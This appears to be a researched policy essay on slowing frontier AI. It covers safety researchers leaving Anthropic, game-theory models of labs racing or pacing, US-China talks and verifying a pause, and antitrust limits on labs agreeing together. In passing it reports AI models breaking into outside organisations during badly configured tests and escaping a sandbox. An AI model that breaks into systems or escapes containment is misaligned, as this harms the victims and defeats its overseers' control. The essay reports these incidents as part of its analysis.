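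Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and Zarkesh later said much the same. Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company, but it doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

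His main objection was to the decision itself. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed the posts in Turkish, he argued that a private company should not start such a gamble, and that anyone who hurries to solve alignment before a rival builds superintelligence must be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He thought a deal between American labs might be a better path, since incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made one more feasible. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

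Benton published his account on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving Anthropic. He describes former colleagues who want to do what is right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He doesn't blame them for staying. He left to join METR because he thinks the public won't support restraint while it can't see what is happening inside the labs. He points out that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing.

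Some of the people who stayed agree with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and once managed Benton, replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reports. Staying despite these views makes sense if leaving would achieve even less.

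How much a researcher achieves by leaving a lab depends on the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretraining researcher quits, the lab takes three months to replace him, and his replacement is 95% as productive. Over two years the lab loses about four months of one person's work. If a safety researcher quits, and the lab again takes three months to find a replacement, who is 60% as productive, it loses more than eleven months of safety work. Someone who thinks the race is too fast would therefore do a little good by quitting pretraining, but might do more harm by quitting safety work. The difference would hold wherever good safety researchers are harder to replace.

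*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety work at a lab does no good overall, because techniques for making models obey instructions also help companies sell them, and a reputation for safety helps labs recruit idealistic people to work on capabilities. This is a fair criticism of some safety research, particularly the kind that makes a model more useful to customers. It applies much less to investigating why a model broke out of a test.

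Carlsmith thinks an employee can do good even at a company that does harm overall, so he would not leave Anthropic merely because he decided it was such a company. He does worry that his views will drift towards those of his colleagues, that owning shares will influence him, and that outsiders will take his presence as an endorsement. He therefore agreed with the company beforehand that he could write freely about anything except his own work there, and he intends to make sure he can afford to leave. Other employees could take the same precautions, because someone who stays in order to speak up loses that reason for staying if they depend too much on the company to do it.

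Leaving publicly also has effects that hiring a replacement can't undo. Another pretraining researcher could do Coxon's old job, but probably wouldn't have got 100 million people to read about the risk. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. Business Standard described the resignation as the latest trigger for the industry leaders' change of tone, though Amodei gave different reasons. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023, including the letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July. Most of those employees did not resign, so quitting isn't the only way to be heard.

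### What the defence excuses

The argument that somebody else would do it excuses a company only for harm that would have happened anyway. That might include harm from the arrival of powerful AI in general. It doesn't include the break-ins by Anthropic's models during badly configured tests, because no rival was about to break into those same organisations. Even if a company has a good reason to be in the field, the argument doesn't excuse it for guarding its model weights poorly or warning a victim late.

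Speed needs a separate justification too. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and needs to stay ahead to influence its rivals. It could wait two months before using its new model to build the next one. If it waits only two weeks, it can't blame its rivals for skipping the other six weeks. A company that is level with its rivals can't wait as long without falling behind, but it still has to explain why it needs to lead when it could have much of the same influence from second place.

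Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so his position doesn't depend entirely on what other companies do. Someone who relied only on the replaceability argument would carry on even then, as long as the company that took its place was slightly worse.

A company that says it races only because its rivals won't stop should welcome a fair agreement under which they all slow down, even if it would lose its lead. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere but that no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown. Zarkesh worries that when a real proposal arrives, Anthropic will find reasonable objections to it, and that even its own staff won't be able to tell whether they object because the proposal is bad or because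 it would put the company behind.

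## Can rivals, including China, agree to slow down?

Most heads of frontier labs say they want the industry to slow down. Even if they all mean it, people can prefer the same outcome and still fail to reach it, because each of them would do better by acting differently. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, helps explain when an agreement to slow down would last.

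### Two labs, two choices

Suppose two equally capable labs each choose whether to race or slow down. A lab that leads alone gains 10, a lab that ties gains 6, and a lab that falls behind gains 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both labs race, 20% if only one does and 5% if neither does. Each lab loses *L* if a catastrophe happens. A lab's payoff is its gain minus its expected loss from a catastrophe, so if both race, each gets 6 − 0.3 × *L*.

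All these numbers are invented. The table gives one lab's payoff for three values of *L*.

| What the labs do | Formula | *L* = 20 | *L* = 30 | *L* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 6 − 0.3*L* | 0 | −3 | −12 |
| It races, its rival paces | 10 − 0.2*L* | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| It paces, its rival races | 2 − 0.2*L* | −2 | −4 | −10 |
| Both pace | 6 − 0.05*L* | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |

If *L* is 20, a lab that expects its rival to pace gets 6 by racing and 5 by pacing, so it races. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 0 by racing and −2 by pacing, so it still races. The rival reasons the same way, and both labs get 0 when they could have had 5 by both pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pace doesn't change the outcome, because each lab gains by breaking its promise.

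If *L* is 30, each lab does best by matching the other. If its rival paces, a lab gets 4.5 from pacing and 4 from racing. If its rival races, it gets −4 from pacing and −3 from racing. The labs can therefore keep an agreement without enforcement, but only if they trust each other. With these payoffs, a lab should pace only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace too.

If *L* is 60, each lab does better by pacing whatever its rival does, and they don't need an agreement at all.

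The labs' behaviour changes when *L*, their loss from a catastrophe, passes about 27, and again at 40. So people who disagree about whether labs can cooperate may actually disagree about how large that loss would be. A company run purely for its shareholders, who can't lose more than the company is worth, might behave as if *L* were 20, even though its engineers, who could die in the catastrophe, would put it at 60.

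The labs may also disagree about *L*. If one thinks it is 60 and the other 20, the worried lab slows down while the other races ahead. The worried lab would gain a lot by convincing its rival that the danger is real, so labs have a selfish reason to publish their accidents.

Real labs choose their speed many times, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose they play the game repeatedly with *L* at 20. A lab that breaks an agreement to pace gains 1 in that round. If its rival notices and races from then on, the lab that cheated loses 5 in every later round, so even a selfish lab would probably keep the agreement. But this works only if the rival finds out soon enough and one round of racing doesn't decide the whole contest, and both conditions are doubtful for AI.

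### What happens in more elaborate models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI first, and each chooses once how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely.

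More surprisingly, the model implies that teams who know too much about a rival's progress will skimp on safety, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). A team that learns it is slightly behind knows it can win by being slightly less careful. The leader can predict this, so it becomes less careful too.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms developing AI can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the best model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm cares only about its profits, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

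The firms can pace in the following way. The firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm in front races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops and waits for safety or its rival to reach it. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they both advance only as fast as safety does. (If the leader starts too far above the threshold, waiting costs it too much, and it races forever.)

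Whether this works depends on the risk, much as it did in the simple game. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate-risk examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

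Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because a firm that stays within the threshold gives up less growth. In the simplest version of the model, if the speed of safety research rises from half to nine-tenths of the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible at a fifth of the previous risk level. This suggests a government could help the labs cooperate by paying for safety research, without regulating them.

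In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by cheating. At intermediate risk levels, pacing may collapse if firms can keep models secret for longer than some maximum time. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to decide how much care to drop, but not to enforce a promise. Labs make these choices continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality on this point. It gives labs a reason to let embedded evaluators see models that the public can't.

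One odd assumption in their model is that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, a lab can move people to safety work, and stronger models may make better research assistants. American companies may also dislike the implication that the leader makes pacing possible by letting its rival catch up, which is hard to combine with keeping a permanent lead.

### Where do 75% and 4.1% come from?

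In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much danger a race adds. He imagines three labs whose AI can automate machine learning engineering, and follows them until their AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| What the three labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race | 75.0% |
| Race, but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
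| Follow a common limit on capability research | 4.1% |

These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 75%, and the assumption that racing labs would finish in 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He chose other inputs to fit that scenario, and writes that the numbers "are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". He treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%.

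The model's 4.1% figure depends heavily on the assumed speed of safety research. In Gan's main example, a year of this research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If alignment research is much less productive than that, a common rule would probably achieve much less.

The rule is also stricter than it sounds, because it requires a cut in research that most people would call a pause. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so halving the share of it that goes to capability research would stretch the 18 months only to 22. To stretch them to 69, as the rule requires, labs would have to cut that share from a half to less than a thousandth, by Gan's formula.

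The comparison between the policies is more useful than the numbers. A compulsory safety budget does less than a common limit because each lab still wants to arrive first. For the same reason, Gan thinks the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, which doesn't limit their speed, won't slow the race. A single lab that adopts the common limit alone also achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. (American companies that agreed on a common limit among themselves might break competition law.)

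One of Gan's results is that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Supporters of open-source AI will like this result, but real labs publish late and keep some work private, and what they do publish also helps foreign rivals.

### How far behind is China?

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so the size of the American lead matters. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that mocks his plan. The lower end of that range fits estimates of how far open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier on cyber tasks.

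The gap in chips seems to be much larger. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, the H200, is not Nvidia's best. Chinese companies partly make up for this by renting computers abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes. Anthropic believes in this policy but would also profit from it, because it competes with the Chinese companies.

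If the US paused with a six-month lead, China could take more than six months to catch up. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, and as it gets closer there is less left to copy. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so we can't use them to predict how long China would really take, but the reasoning seems sound.

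President Trump thinks fears about AI going rogue are overblown, and wrote of a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China", as quoted in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. People who take the danger seriously can also share his worry about China. If a Chinese lab overtook the American ones during a pause, the world would still get the dangerous models. And if AI speeds up AI research, the leading lab may keep widening its lead, so the United States might never catch up. Bessent also regards the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using.

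This objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A six-week delay seems unlikely to let a country that is at least six months behind take the lead. The objection also assumes that China won't slow down too.

### How China has responded

In his September essay, Amodei argued for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

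The state newspaper China Daily took a similar position, writing that the American companies wanted "to blunt China's AI advance" and that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But it said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. It perhaps objected more to Amodei's terms than to slowing down itself.

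Chinese leaders also worry about AI. Xi Jinping said in July that it should always remain under human control, and anyone who fears losing that control has a reason to want everybody to slow down. But TVN24 reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned of AI propaganda campaigns and named Claude and an OpenAI cyber model as threats. Leaders worried about American hacking tools may conclude that China needs better ones.

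Some Chinese researchers feel as trapped as their American counterparts. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, expects AI to match him soon at the specialised programming he has spent years learning. He wrote in September that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates his post, in which he also says that if Anthropic permanently controlled the best AI, it would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The comparison is absurd, but ChinaTalk found overwhelming support for the post on Chinese technology forums.

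So engineers in each country think they must race because the other country can't be trusted with the lead. In the game above, this is the case where *L* is 30 and neither lab expects its rival to pace.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington but didn't sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). The two governments did say they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the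 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The incident channel could be very useful if an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened between the United States and China. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network during a test, the company might not know for weeks, and the Chinese government would have no obvious way to tell the accident from an act of war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for this reason. But the investor Stephen Wu points out that its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the phone.

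It also depends on both sides keeping communication open. China suspended a hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in 2023 but used it very little. Their military officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026.

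Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. Xi spoke more broadly, saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

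Three days before that meeting, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, much as Amodei had asked. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders were friendly in public but didn't settle their disputes over chips. They plan to meet again in Miami in December.

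Nothing the two leaders have announced would make either country develop AI more slowly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If Chan is right about that, a president worried about losing that lead might be less willing to negotiate.

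### When would a pause suit both countries?

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause can be in a country's own interest. They consider two countries that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause and take maximum precautions. The result depends on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

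They find four possible situations:

- Both countries race, even though they know it may ruin them both. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing alone.
- The leader pauses, while the country behind sees its chance and races.
- Both pause, because each thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing.

The simple game with two labs can produce all four. It produces the third when only one lab thinks *L* is high. Which one arises depends on what leaders believe about the danger, whether or not they are right, so a president who thinks the fears are overblown will race.

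The paper argues that there is little room for a pause now, but that the room is growing because people are taking the risk more seriously. Its evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, many of them American, which are very weak evidence of what Xi believes. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

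Their result about the winner's advantage implies that countries find it easier to pause when losing would be less terrible. In the two-lab game with *L* at 30, suppose a lab that falls behind gains 4 instead of 2. Pacing against a racing rival then gives −2, which is better than the −3 from racing, so both labs pace without having to trust each other. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore help bring about a pause as much as a frightening accident could. Talk of locking in a permanent lead makes a pause harder, because it leads the other country to expect that second place will be unbearable.

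### Slow down within the lead, or pause and negotiate?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to avoid a reckless race with China, but they propose nearly opposite ways to do it.

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible and use some of it for safety. His November essay again paired rules for American labs with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He hopes for coordination with China but makes it the last of his three steps. NPR quotes him as writing that any such agreement needs "ironclad verifiability", unless it is so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

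Amodei hopes this plan will gain a year or two for alignment, but a lead of six to 12 months would provide one year at most, and only if all of it were used. Better export controls might lengthen the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. If they don't, Amodei will have to accept less time or include China in the slowdown.

Slowing down within the lead could backfire. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that some rules reduce the risk from the leading country's own AI but increase the total risk when the other country keeps racing. One such rule delays the use of new models in research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up when the technology is most dangerous. In Gan's example, rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid this problem, and so do measures that slow the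 follower. The second finding supports Amodei's case for export controls.

The AI Futures Project wants American labs to pause first. Lifland thinks this would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and that it should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. The slowdown he thinks safety requires is much longer than any American lead, so China would have to slow down as well.

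A pause would be a much more convincing signal than an essay. If *L* is 30 in the game, seeing a rival stop might be enough to reassure a lab. But if China's leaders think *L* is only 20, they will welcome the American pause and carry on. The United States would then have used up part of its lead to learn that China won't pause too. Negotiations can also be slow. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles lasted two and a half years, longer than the lead that either Amodei or Lifland assumes.

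Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama, wants to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models, NPR reports. The freeze would last until both governments can make sure that AI won't escape human control. Neither country would have to stop first, but both would keep racing while they talked.

The choice depends mostly on how the Chinese government would react, which nobody outside it knows. A short pause with a fixed end date would be a fairly low-risk way to find out. If China did nothing in return, American labs could restart after a month or two with most of their lead intact. But China might reasonably ignore such a small gesture, particularly if the chip restrictions stayed in place.

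### Checking that the other side has stopped

A government that agrees to a pause needs to know that the other one has paused too. Gan describes how verification would work under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only at sites the inspectors have checked.

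Inspectors won't find everything. Suppose a country has a million chips and can hide 5% of them, or 50,000. If its stock doubles every six months, it will have 16 million chips after two years, and 5% will be 800,000. The inspectors would be missing the same share as before, but the country could train a much bigger model in secret.

In Gan's model, both countries stop developing more capable AI but keep buying chips. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to reach the frontier. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The other country has to discover the cheating and respond within that time, so it needs more monitoring as the time shrinks. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and the agreement collapses.

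| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The decimals are falsely precise, since Gan assumed the costs, the benefits and the speed of catching up. But even the longest period in the table is about half the five years that Plan A requires. A real five-year agreement would probably need several of these improvements together.

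Rivals with equal computing power find it even harder to pause. The country behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls therefore make a pause easier to enforce, though they also make China less willing to agree to one.

The most direct solution would be to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. If both countries stopped adding chips, a secret project could get faster only through better algorithms. But hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI also rely on these chips, so this limit would make the pause much more expensive. Inspection raises a different problem, because inspectors checking that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn things that its owner considers military secrets.

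Governments could start small, by declaring their largest data centres or inviting each other to watch one model being tested. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would fall far short of letting Chinese inspectors count chips in American data centres. But training inspectors and agreeing on what they may see would take years, and inspections get harder as the number of chips grows, so a government that might want a pause in 2030 has good reason to begin now.

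## Would an agreement between companies be legal, and fair to smaller ones?

Governments may need years to prepare inspections, but a few American labs could agree to slow down much sooner. Such an agreement might be illegal, even if the labs sincerely want to make AI safer.

### Why judges distrust rivals who agree to do less

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists because customers usually do better when companies have to compete for them. Suppose three labs each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months, largely to stop customers leaving for a better one. If they agree to make one model a year instead, each saves $5 billion a year. Few customers leave, because nobody offers anything better, and those who stay pay the same price for older models. The labs may have agreed purely for safety, but the agreement would be just as profitable if they cared nothing about it.

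The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Taken literally, this would cover almost every contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed Amodei's September proposal, describes two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or to limit output for its own sake, are illegal "per se", so a court won't consider whether they did any good. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

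A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output. If a court treated it as "per se" illegal, the firm thinks even a compelling safety argument would probably fail. A promise to fund safety research together, while each lab sets its own timetable, would look very different legally.

The rule of reason might not help the labs much either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The Society argued that competition would push engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that a company can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. This is a problem for the labs, whose main argument is that competition makes them go too fast. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects the views of unnamed competition experts, one contributor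 suggests that the 1978 ruling may stop officials from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more hopeful. According to Clubic, a French technology site, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. If so, safety would be a benefit that a court can weigh, since a disaster might leave the industry with very little to sell.

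Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets companies working together on something useful accept limits that are secondary to the project and reasonably necessary for it. Two labs that test each other's models could perhaps agree not to release them until the tests are finished. But the defence is much weaker if slowing down is the whole point of the agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their own case by presenting a slowdown as the goal. He says they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from those.

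The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, so it can't be illegal "per se". A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit normally pays three times the damage it caused, but members of a venture that has notified the government pay only the actual damage. Labs could use this law for a shared project on alignment. However, the Act doesn't generally protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, which is the purpose of a pacing agreement.

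### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They sued in a federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

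Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They point to the essay and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they also say the coordination began in July with the lab employees' open letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but they aren't asking the companies to ignore the dangers of AI. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

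The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to something. Three executives praised an essay, but that is not clearly an agreement, especially as nobody announced a limit or a date. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, which suggests he thought the labs had not yet held them. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because its signers were asking the US government for help, and the law generally protects people who petition the government together. Still, companies can make an illegal agreement without writing it down. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs may see what the labs said to each other in private.

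The subscribers also need to show that they lost something. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, so it is hard to argue that progress stopped. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar case, in which consumers said that Google had stifled innovation by paying to be the default search engine. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would have the same problem proving that they lost a model that nobody trained. They would have a better case if a lab had finished a model and then withheld it because of a deal with its rivals.

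The Legal 500's update, dated 8 November, mentions no ruling in the AI case. The suit looks weak, but it may still make company lawyers nervous about the next joint statement. A government investigation would be a bigger worry because, according to Clubic, it could last for years and require millions of pages of documents even if it found no wrongdoing.

### Sharing warnings, sharing tests and slowing down together

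Much of the argument over whether AI companies need an exemption from competition law is confused because people use "safety cooperation" to mean very different activities.

Sharing information about threats is the least controversial form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause competition problems. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covers technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack and ways to defend against it. It does not cover information about prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

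So a lab can be fairly comfortable telling its rivals about a trick that gets past its filters. It can't rely on the statement if it tells them when it will release its next model, or agrees with them on how capable that model should be. The statement describes only how the agencies intend to use their powers. A judge might find it persuasive, but a subscriber or a state government could still sue.

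Common safety tests are a little riskier. Labs could save a lot of work by agreeing on how to check whether a model will break out of a sandbox. But *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary from aicentral, points out that a company that helps set the pass mark also influences when a competitor may release its model. The company might favour a test that its own model passes easily. One of the Chamber's experts recommends leaving the work to a standard-setting organisation. This would help if smaller companies had a real say, but another expert warns that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

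The law is more likely to prevent joint limits on speed than other forms of restraint. A lab may train more slowly on its own, as Anthropic did when it postponed its pretraining run, and it may admit embedded evaluators without consulting anyone. But a lab that will slow down only if its rivals do needs a promise from them, and that promise might be illegal.

Most current and former officials oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). He thinks the companies want barriers that keep out challengers, and said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division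 under Biden, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

Kanter is probably right about warnings and most tests. But his argument doesn't show that the labs could legally agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and he doesn't seem to want to let them. He and Amodei are partly talking about different things, so Amodei's request for a waiver is more reasonable than officials make it sound when they reply that safety work is already legal.

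Altman said that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this to airlines helping each other with safety. The comparison is a good one for sharing incident reports, but it does little to justify a joint slowdown, because airlines that share those reports don't agree to fly fewer planes.

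### The carmakers' mistake

An agreement about safety can also be illegal because it makes products less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, or about $1 billion, over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The companies had met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They could have built cars that cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. They also settled on the sizes of the fluid tanks, so no company had to worry that a rival would sell a cleaner car.

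The Commission allowed some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the tank. A standard opening made the technology easier to use without stopping anyone from improving it.

The case is not a precedent against slowing AI, because the carmakers held back a technology that protected people, while the labs would be holding back one that might hurt them. But a badly written pacing agreement could repeat the carmakers' mistake. Suppose the labs agree to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, and one of them later decides that 60 days would be safer. That lab can wait longer if the 14 days are only a minimum. If they are also a maximum, set so that no lab has to explain to customers or regulators why a competitor is more careful, the agreement looks a lot like the deal over the tanks. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and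 formerly the second most senior official in the antitrust division, has warned that a joint agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the labs to accusations of this kind.

### What guidance do companies have?

Companies have less official guidance on working with competitors than they had two years ago. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on which kinds of collaboration between competitors they would accept, but they withdrew these in December 2024 without replacing them. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) explains that the agencies asked the public for ideas about a new version in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

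Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to address AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said that none had asked. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). This exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still discussing what guidance the agencies should give.

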